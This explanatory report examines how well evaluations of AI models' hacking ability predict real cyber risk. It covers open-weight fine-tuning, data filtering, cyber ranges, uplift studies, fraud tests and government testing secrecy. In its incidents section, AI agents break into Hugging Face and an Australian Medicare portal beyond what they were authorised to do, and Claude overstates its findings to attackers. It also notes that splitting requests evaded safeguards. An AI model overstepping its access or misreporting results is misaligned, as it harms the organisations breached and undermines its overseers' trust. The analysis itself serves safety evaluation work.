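OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release has to test the ways a malicious user could feasibly modify the model, including by fine-tuning. OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model using its own training technology and concluded that even this version did not reach High capability in hacking.

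The fine-tuning barely improved the model's hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's paper on the experiment, gives several reasons. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and letting it browse the web didn't seem to help. Most of its failures came from weak agent skills, such as planning and using tools, which it had already been trained in heavily. OpenAI also let the model make many attempts and trained it on examples, but the training on examples brought only minor gains.

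This is reassuring about gpt-oss, but later Chinese models improved a great deal with more training. Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 through post-training alone. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Kimi K3.1 Pro is also a post-trained version of Kimi K3. Moonshot used far more reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for succeeding at practice tasks) across hundreds of fields.

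These results are compatible with OpenAI's. If a model fails at hacking mainly because it is a poor agent, a little training in hacking won't help much. Long training to make it a better agent might, but that needs far more computing power and expertise.

Cheap fine-tuning can work well for narrower tasks. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (2026) trained six small open-weight models to defend a computer network in a game. The best, with 7 billion parameters, had an error score of 217 (lower is better), compared with 511 for the best of four low-cost proprietary models without this training. The game was simplified and tested only defence, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning would make a small model a good attacker. But it is a reason not to assume the gpt-oss result applies to every cyber task.

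### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing training data

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and said it had removed cyber-related training data to limit misuse. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

The evidence comes from xdev-bench-hard, an in-house test that Moonshot hasn't published. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to run code of its own choosing. Moonshot had found that hacking ability rose steadily with post-training, and traced this to security material in the training text and security exercises in the reinforcement learning. It removed both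 and kept the general coding tasks.

| Model | Score on xdev-bench-hard | Equivalent out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

All five scores correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 21, so the test may have only 21 tasks. In that case, removing the data lowered the model's score by two tasks, which could easily be due to chance. Even if the test has 42 tasks, a difference of four wouldn't be conclusive. The improvement on Kimi K3 is much too large to be due to chance.

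Moonshot may have slightly reduced the model's hacking ability compared with a version the public never had, but the model it released still solved more than twice as many of these tasks as its predecessor. The headline *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* could easily lead a reader to think the new model is worse at hacking than its predecessor.

Moonshot also argues that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored slightly higher than K3.1 Pro, which is better evidence that K3.1 Pro adds little risk. But Moonshot made all of these measurements itself.

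Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. CAISI and AISI had measured 32% for Kimi K3 in July, when the leading American models averaged 76%. The testers and probably the setups differed, so the size of the increase is uncertain. If the scores are accurate and comparable, a model built from Kimi K3 had reached the July frontier about three months after the institutes found Kimi K3 "significantly below" it. The frontier had also advanced by then, with GPT-6 Astra at 100% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 91% in the same list of scores.

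No outside test of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability appears to be public. As of November 25, AISI's list of its work included neither such a test nor the promised test of Kimi K3.

### Whether fine-tuning would bring the ability back

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether fine-tuning restores what Moonshot removed. The closest evidence comes from biology, and it is mixed. In 2025, researchers from the University of Oxford, the research group EleutherAI and AISI trained a language model from scratch after removing material related to biological threats, about 8% to 9% of the total, from its training data. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Filtered Data Stops Openly Available AI Models from Performing Dangerous Tasks* reports that the model withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on more than 300 million tokens of that kind of material. In October 2026, AISI reported that data filtering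 in open-weight models of proteins was effective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

Moonshot's method may well be less durable than the 2025 one. The Oxford team kept the dangerous knowledge out of training from the start. Moonshot began with Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the exploit tasks, so its filtering could only limit what the model learned afterwards. Hacking also overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, an ability Moonshot deliberately kept. Someone who wanted to restore the missing ability would therefore start with a model that already programs very well, and could train it on the many public reports of software flaws.

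The model's size is a more practical obstacle. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and IT之家 puts the weights at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, which is far too much for a home computer. Fine-tuning it would take a large number of servers, but only one group has to do it and share the result. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the licence allows people to modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model, and criminals could ignore any restrictions anyway.

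Even if attackers could not undo any of the filtering, the released model would still solve 81% of Moonshot's exploit tasks. That remaining capability matters more than whether an attacker could recover the nine or ten points that filtering removed.

### Cheaper runs and better tools

A model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights as it gets cheaper to run, because attackers can afford more attempts. The table uses AISI's July 2026 estimates for a 100-million-token run on a cyber range. The last column is an illustration based on an assumed 0.5% chance that each model completes an attack in any one run.

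| Model | Cost per run | Runs for $1,000 | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 | $85 | 11 | 5% |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | 21 | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | 840 | 99% |

An evaluator who gave each of these models ten runs would probably see no successes from any of them. The calculation doesn't show that V4-Pro is the most dangerous, because its real chance of completing The Last Ones may be zero, in which case more attempts wouldn't help. Its low price matters more for shorter tasks. Among the shorter tasks that both V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. These figures are based on developers' advertised prices, but AISI used other providers for the open-weight models, so actual costs may differ.

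Prices can fall quickly between versions. Moonshot charges a third less for K3.1 Pro than for Kimi K3, which it launched three months earlier. Better models can also fail less often. In tests for OpenAI, Irregular found that the average cost per success on its multi-stage attack scenarios was 2.7 times lower for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4.

Scaffolds also improve after a model is tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes its model's hacking ability as "competent but clearly bounded", based on 50 capture-the-flag challenges from Irregular, and adds that a stronger scaffold would probably raise the scores. A scaffold written next year will work with an open-weight model tested today. No provider can change or withdraw an open-weight model once it is in use, which AISI lists as one of the benefits of such models, but this benefits attackers as well.

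### When to test again

AISI already retests models in some cases, as it did with the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint. In its July comparison of open and closed models, it promised to keep evaluating leading open-weight models, but it set no date or event that would require it to repeat a test. A rule could name such events in advance:

- **A new checkpoint or further post-training.** Evaluators could first rerun the tasks that the earlier version narrowly failed.
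- **A change to the safeguards, or a new jailbreak.** If the finding depends on safeguards, testers should check the configuration that customers actually get. For GPT-5.5, that would mean completing the check that the configuration problem prevented.
- **A fine-tuned version that does clearly better at hacking.** The finding about the original open-weight model should then carry a warning.
- **A scaffold that greatly improves results on similar tasks.**
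- **A large fall in price.** A tenfold fall lets an attacker make ten times as many attempts for the same money.
- **Evidence that criminals are using the model in successful attacks.**

Evaluators won't hear about every private scaffold or fine-tuned copy, so a finding also needs an expiry date. Three months would be reasonable for a leading open-weight model. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about two months after releasing GLM-5.2, and Moonshot followed Kimi K3 with K3.1 Pro after a little over three months. A longer period based on past trends could easily be too generous. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded even that trend.

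Staff time probably costs more than computing power in a retest, since people have to set up the tests and read the transcripts. But a short retest could show whether a full one is worthwhile.

Retesting helps most with closed-weight models, because the developer can still act on a bad result. With an open-weight model, testers need to try fine-tuning, better scaffolds and many cheap attempts before release, while the developer can still withhold the weights.

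## Whether test networks predict attacks on real ones

Retesting a model on the same cyber range won't show whether the range resembles the networks that criminals attack. Some differences make a range easier to attack than a real network, and others hide ways a model could help an attacker.

| | Cyber range | Real attack | Effect on how reassuring a failed test is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders and alarms | No defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms | People or software may notice the attacker and respond | More reassuring |
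| Way in | Evaluators give the model access | The attacker has to find, steal or buy access | More reassuring |
| Path through the network | The designers planted one | There may be none, or a much shorter one | Depends on the target |
| Human help | None | A person can take over when the model gets stuck | Less reassuring |
| Choice of target | One network | Thousands of networks | Less reassuring |
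| Fraud and phishing | No employees to deceive | Attackers can trick people as well as machines | Less reassuring |

CAISI and AISI acknowledged the first three differences when they assessed Kimi K3. These differences mostly weaken the evidence that a model that succeeds on a test network could also attack a real one. After Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", for example, AISI wrote that it couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. But a low-risk finding usually rests on a failure, and a model that can't get through an undefended network is unlikely to do better against a defended one. The differences in the last three rows are more likely to cause a false negative, where a model fails the test but could attack a real network.

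Starting inside the network is also less of an advantage than it seems. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2026) describes "assumed breach" exercises, in which companies have testers attack from the inside because they expect some real attacker to get that far. Criminals can also buy access from hackers, who often resell it after breaking into a network, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

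The planted path guarantees that a range can be solved, while a real network may have no way in. But The Last Ones takes 32 steps, and an attacker might need only three to break into a company that keeps an administrator's password in a shared folder. A model that stalls at step 11 of the range could still break into that company.

A single test network also can't reflect an attacker's ability to try many targets. A model that can break into only 1% of small companies' networks would probably fail a test on one of them, but a criminal who used it on 1,000 could expect to break into about ten.

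### Adding defenders

A few researchers have measured how much defenders matter. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) sent an attacking AI agent into simulated networks, first unopposed and then against AI agents that tightened security, watched for intruders and responded to them. Two of the scenarios below use MHBench, an open-source platform for building such networks.

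| Scenario | Without a defender | With a defender |
|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 machines | Captured every flag | Captured none |
| MHBench, 30 machines | Captured every flag | Captured none |
| Military intelligence exercise | Took over all 16 machines | Took over none |
| Company network | Took over 11 of 13 machines | Took over 45% fewer, at a third of the speed |

These results probably show defenders at their best. The MHBench figures come from the most effective of three ways of deploying the defending agents, and those runs lasted only an hour, so a patient attacker might have done better. When the weaker alias2-mini, a small model from Alias Robotics, defended the company network, the attacker took over 11 machines, as many as with no defender. The small model detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger one had, but it failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself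 out.

The experiment suggests that success on an undefended test network can greatly overstate the danger to an organisation with good, active defences. It offers little reassurance to a small business without security staff or defending agents.

Defences also have to detect the attack. In July 2026, AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* described tests on a copy of the institute's own research platform, with the same detection systems as the real one. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One model found a way to do this by chaining five steps, using under £150 of tokens. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. More advanced monitoring flagged some of it, such as repeated attempts to assume other credentials.

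The lack of alarms on a range may matter little for organisations with only basic monitoring. The exercise didn't test whether security staff could have removed the agent from the network, because AISI was looking for flaws to fix. AISI has since built harder ranges, such as Zero Energy. OpenAI's two Astra models got through that one, but such defences may still be a serious obstacle for weaker models.

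### A live network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested agents on a university's live computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. They paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for security flaws for at least ten hours, and gave several AI agents the same job. They scored each participant on how serious the flaws were and how much skill it took to find and exploit them.

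Their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, found nine valid flaws when it ran a mixture of models and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 an hour for a professional tester.

GPT-5's results show how badly a benchmark can predict performance on a live network:

| Scaffold running GPT-5 | Cybench challenges solved | Score on the live network |
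|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 48.6% | 53.2 |
| CyAgent | 45.9% | 19.4 |

The two scaffolds scored nearly the same on Cybench, but ARTEMIS scored almost three times as high as CyAgent on the live network. Lin and colleagues attribute this to better planning and organisation, which matter less on short puzzles with a single machine. An evaluator with only the Cybench scores would have had no reason to think that CyAgent was limiting GPT-5's performance. Some of the gap could be luck, since the study reports one live result for each setup.

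The study doesn't show how the agents would have fared against a hostile security team. The university had approved the testing, and someone from its IT department watched the logs for problems while the agents worked. A real intruder would have risked being blocked.

*When AI Leaves the Lab*, from Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes another exercise on code from real systems. Teams from nine government organisations used AI to search their public code for flaws. They spent £13,000 on tokens and got 407 findings, including critical ones. They concluded that with the right setup, many models at or near the frontier are about equally good at scanning code. If the same is true for attackers, a government's finding that a model is a few months behind the leaders is weak evidence of how useful it would be for scanning code. But finding a flaw in code is only one part of an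 attack, and other controls already protected against some of these flaws.

### How much AI helps human attackers

Ranges test models working alone. Uplift studies compare people who have AI with people who don't, to measure how much a model helps a person.

AISI commissioned a randomised trial from RAND, a US research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues randomly gave half of 157 participants access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). Participants attempted three complete attack chains, which involved skills such as moving through networks and exploiting software flaws.

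| Measure | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in completion of the easiest chain with AI | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed of those who finished a challenge with AI | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

The effects were generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Refusals also slowed people down. Half of those with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those who did needed three or more follow-up messages.

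This is weak evidence that AI hardly helps. If the participants had been split evenly by skill and access to AI, each group would have had about 39 people, and the margin of error on the 18-point increase would have been roughly 20 points. The true effect for novices could then have been anything from zero to nearly 40 points. The harder chains were also too hard to measure partial help, because someone who got halfway with AI instead of a tenth of the way would still have counted as a failure.

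In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, RAND researchers Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to AI agents, using Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while the human participants had eight hours. The researchers wrote simple prompts that drew on no real hacking knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

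RAND published the human study on May 28, 2026, but the follow-up describes what models could do by April. An official who took the May study as evidence of low risk would have been relying on an already outdated result. The follow-up also has limits. Its challenges had no active defenders, and one model saved time by building on what another had left behind. It also didn't test novices using the agents, so it isn't an uplift study.

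Few good studies measure how much AI helps people hack. *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) tested 48 people, half of them novices, on working out what programs did without seeing the source code, once with AI and once without. The comparison was properly controlled but covered only one of the skills an attacker needs. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 contestants who used an AI assistant in a 24-hour contest. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compared one novice using an AI agent with contest entrants.

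The largest dataset comes from a 72-hour contest run by Hack The Box, a company that provides hacking exercises. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 120 teams with AI agents completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than 958 human-only teams. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams gained a lot and less skilled teams did worse. RAND, by contrast, estimates that novices gain more. The contest didn't randomly assign AI to teams, so better teams may have been more likely to enter with it. Neither result is strong enough to establish who benefits most.

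### Fraud

An attacker who can trick an employee into making a payment may not need to hack anything. AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* covers three such crimes: romance scams, impersonating a chief executive and identity theft. For each, AISI simulated requests from a non-technical person, a technically skilled person and an organised group. The tests ran over several steps, as a criminal's conversation with a chatbot would.

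AISI ran more than 20,000 evaluations on 14 models. It used scoring guides written with law-enforcement experts to judge whether each answer was usable in a fraud and whether it gave better information than a basic web search. It scored 88.5% of answers low on usability and 67.5% low on improvement over a web search. Only 5% to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialised insight.

AISI concluded that text-based models give limited practical help with fraud, and *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) calls the current risks "relatively minimal". But nearly all the usable answers came from open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards, so the average across models is misleading. Suppose 13 models never help and the fourteenth gives a usable answer 80% of the time. The average would be under 6%, but a criminal would use the fourteenth.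 A low-risk finding would be better based on the score of the most helpful model that criminals can get.

Larger and newer models didn't give more help, so a hacking score would be a poor guide to a model's usefulness for fraud. AISI found that safeguards mattered most. Splitting a request into innocent-looking parts worked better than asking openly, though the answers were still mostly of little use.

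The framework leaves out cloned voices and fake videos, as AISI acknowledges. It also measures the quality of answers, while a scammer may care more about quantity. A model that writes ordinary messages could still be very useful to someone running 50 romance scams at once.

### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November report by the US Congress's audit agency, describes a February 2026 attack by someone with little skill. The attacker used several commercial AI services and passwords stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check, which GAO describes as exploiting gaps in basic security. A model that can't build an exploit for Chrome could still have helped. But GAO doesn't say in its summary how much the AI contributed, and ordinary software can also try stolen passwords.

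In another case, from June 2026, an attacker had AI agents test malicious code against different security products to find ways to avoid detection. A range with no defensive tools is easier to attack, but it can't measure how well a model might help an attacker evade such tools.

The best-known case is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack. The group relied mostly on standard, freely available hacking tools.

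Claude claimed to have found passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported doubts about how independently Claude had worked. Even so, the campaign involved conditions that range tests leave out. The model had human supervisors and about 30 targets, and the attackers needed only a few successes.

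Anthropic's report doesn't name the version of Claude, so outsiders can't compare the campaign with a pre-release evaluation. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, released that May, are plausible candidates. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* reports that Opus 4 solved 31 of 48 hacking challenges and Sonnet 4 solved 25. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) described "significant progress", and Anthropic later said its evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. If either model was involved, the campaign isn't a clear false negative, because the published tests had pointed to growing ability.

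Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse over the following months. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and one Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations, so attackers can evidently do serious harm with models below the frontier. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its more capable Fable and Mythos models, but this may be because they have stronger safeguards rather than because attackers weren't interested in them.

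#### Breaches by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal hacking evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that an internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the models carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems.

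This is strong evidence that hacking ability can carry over from tests to real companies, even when nobody has told the model to attack them. But it isn't evidence that a low-risk finding was wrong, because OpenAI (2026) says the main model was a research prototype that it never intended to release.

An OpenAI agent had also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, that June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. The breach shows that agents can get into real government systems, but not how often they would succeed.

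#### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Binance's investigation, the hackers spent months preparing, which included sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal pointed out in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the tool belonged to Binance, and he argued that the other steps needed no AI.

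If Segal is right, tests of the attackers' models would have done almost nothing to predict this theft. The attackers used the victim's own AI against it, which is a different risk from using a model to write exploits. Counting the theft as an AI-enabled attack without explaining this would exaggerate what hackers can do with AI.

### Why incidents don't give an error rate

Reports of real attacks don't contain enough information to calculate how often evaluators miss a dangerous model. That rate is the number of dangerous models that got a low-risk finding divided by the number of all dangerous models tested, and the reports include neither figure.

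Companies choose which incidents to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical ones. A larger Anthropic study covers 832 accounts banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found these accounts through its own automated safeguards and investigations, so the data doesn't include attackers who evaded both. The study also excludes banned accounts for which Anthropic lacked enough detail to assess the attackers' methods, according to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026).

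Victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. When Hugging Face first reported that an AI agent had broken in, it didn't know which model the agent ran on. AISI notes that criminals often conceal fraud and that reports don't always name the model. The February attacker in GAO's report used several AI services, so even a full list of those services wouldn't show which one mattered.

Successful attackers also have reason to stay quiet, and open-weight models make that easier because no company sees the requests. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with a closed-weight model and 100 with an open-weight one. The closed model's developer detects 50 of the attacks made with it from account activity and reports them publicly. Victims of the open-model attacks notice 10 of them and identify the model in two. The public record would then include 50 attacks with the closed model and two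 with the open one, even though criminals used both equally often.

A low-risk finding about an open-weight model could look well supported long after criminals started using the model. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies and security researchers build a shared database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity. To help check low-risk findings, each entry would need to identify the exact model version and list the steps the AI carried out. Even a good database would miss many attacks, but it could show that a particular finding was wrong.

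## Secrecy, deadlines and independence in government testing

Attacks seldom reveal that a low-risk finding was wrong, so an independent check of the test is the best chance of catching a mistake. In 2026 the US government made such checks harder by creating a classified cyber benchmark and restricting what its civilian testers could publish.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' hacking abilities. They also had to choose a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it, after consulting officials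 such as the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. Developers and researchers see the assessments only "as appropriate".

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom it and officials choose together. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing.

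The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply with the order. The order doesn't mention CAISI, and the director of its parent agency, NIST, has only a consulting role.

Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, objected that the designation itself isn't voluntary. "The NSA makes that call through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest," he wrote, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Developers can still decline to hand over a model, and the NSA would presumably struggle to test an unreleased one without their help.

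### Below the threshold

A covered model may get up to a month of government testing and a limited first release. The framework provides for neither if a model isn't covered, so the government in effect treats that model as low-risk, even without a written finding that it is.

A model may lack the designation because it scored below the threshold, was never tested or was exempt. Suppose developers release 40 models in a year, and the government tests 12 and designates five. Outsiders could not tell the seven models that scored below the threshold from the 28 that were not tested.

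The framework's exemptions currently include open-weight models, whose release nobody can undo. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either of the last two conditions. Officials told companies they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Adding them would help only if their developers took part, and a Chinese company has little reason to give the NSA an unreleased model.

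### What secrecy protects and what it hides

There are good reasons to keep parts of a hacking test secret. Tasks may contain unpatched software flaws, and developers could train their models on published tasks. Attackers could also learn which techniques the government can detect. Semafor argued that learning early what models can do in cyberattacks gives the government a head start, and that it would want to keep this knowledge private anyway. But it also pointed out that governments don't use secret tests to approve medicines or cars.

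Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Anyone can spot the two conflicting apprentice scores in the published report on o1. A classified assessment could contain a much worse error, and only a few people with security clearances could notice it. The order doesn't require the agencies to report results to Congress or to have anyone outside government review them.

The government could keep the tasks secret and still publish a good deal.

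| Information | Risk of publishing it | Mistake it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | High, since attackers and developers could both use them | Tasks much harder than the attacks they represent |
| Threshold | Moderate, since a developer could aim just below it | A threshold that is too high |
| A model's score | Some, since it helps attackers choose a model | A result that conflicts with other evaluators' tests |
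| Model version, scaffold, token budget and number of attempts | Low | Weak elicitation, or a test of the wrong version |
| Rules on which models to test | Low | Dangerous models that nobody has to test |

AISI keeps many of its tasks private but publishes scores. The White House is withholding even the information in the last row. The Next Web reports that the benchmarks and threshold are classified but the framework isn't, and quotes an official as saying "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

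The administration finalized the framework in August and briefed a handful of companies. According to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), people in the industry worried that other firms might stay out because they didn't know enough about it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the framework documents. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but by early November the administration had declined to produce key documents, as reported in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

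### What CAISI was allowed to publish

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. CAISI kept testing models internally. The article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, describes a struggle within the administration over who should control model testing.

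Yet CAISI released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17 and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23. Agencies were still carrying out the order then, since the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* puts the deadline for the benchmark and framework at August 1. Either the instruction was lifted early or it allowed exceptions.

The most likely explanation seems to be an exception for Chinese models. Both July assessments covered Chinese models, as did the September assessment of GLM-5.3. Politicians also wanted this work published. On June 26 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, and praised CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones (Budd, 2026).

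But even the assessments of Chinese models may have had limits. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to study censorship and Communist Party talking points in Chinese models, and to publish the results as appropriate. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, complained in August that CAISI had reportedly dropped this subject from its latest publications (Khanna, 2026). By November, the center had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

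If CAISI publishes only on Chinese models, readers can check some of the evidence that those models are behind, but they can't check its findings about American ones. If CAISI wrongly judged an American model to be weak at hacking, the public might never learn that it had made that judgement.

Findings can also be out of date by the time they are published. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written in August 2026 by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, says that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four to eight months, so a finding delayed that long may describe a gap that has already closed.

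### The withdrawal of Mythos and Fable

The government's decisions don't always follow from published tests. On June 12, 2026, it forced Anthropic to pull its two most powerful models from the market, according to Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that they returned on July 1.

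No published government test seems to explain either decision. The order's benchmark probably wasn't ready, since the agencies had seven more weeks to build it. The withdrawal may have been a false alarm that officials corrected after 19 days, or a response to a real danger that Anthropic then fixed or officials later decided to accept. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests a political motive, because the administration had been feuding with Anthropic for almost a year. This is a guess, but the government published nothing that would rule it out.

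On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had made such a request before a launch. OpenAI complied but said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, according to the risk intelligence company RANE (2026).

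Critics with different politics agree that the new system is compulsory in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a de facto involuntary licensing regime. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it "voluntary" in name only.

These cases make it hard to judge a model's risk from whether it is on sale. Customers can't tell whether a model is available because it passed a test, because nobody tested it or because officials changed their minds.

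### Time, money and access

Thirty days is plenty of time to run the tests, since even a long attack on a cyber range takes less than a day and evaluators can run many at once. Evaluators need the time to repair tools, try other scaffolds and read transcripts.

Officials have asked companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible, according to Axios. Testing these versions makes the finding more likely to apply to the model customers get, but it leaves less time to act on a bad result. If a tool breaks two days before the deadline, evaluators have to either report a score that may be too low or ask the developer to wait.

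CAISI also has little money for this work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, warned that a proposed testing requirement would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The former State Department official thinks $60 million a year would pay for regular testing, six times what CAISI gets.

Developers also control much of what evaluators can see. NIST says developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, which suggests that they don't always. An evaluator that embarrasses a company might get less access next time, which gives it a reason to be lenient, although no public evidence shows that this has changed a CAISI finding. Private evaluators have the same problem because, as the Associated Press notes, AI companies can limit their access or stop using them.

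CAISI isn't well placed to resist pressure from above either. Its director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more money and influence.

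### The interest in showing that rivals are behind

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick oversees CAISI, and his department has made it the AI industry's main point of contact in government. According to NIST, one purpose of CAISI's agreements with American developers is to understand "the state of international AI competition." A finding that a Chinese model trails American ones is therefore good news for the department and for the companies CAISI works with.

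This interest could affect how findings are presented even if nobody changes a score. The Kimi K3 assessment put the gap with American models ahead of the warning about small networks. That order suited the Commerce Department, though it could also have been an ordinary editorial choice. There is little reason to doubt the comparison itself, because AISI also put its name to the assessment and Irregular's test results were consistent with the ranking.

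Political interests can also lead people to overstate the risk. People who want to restrict Chinese models have reason to stress their dangers, as do American companies that compete with those models. Publishing the scores and the names of the comparison models protects against both overstating and understating the risk.

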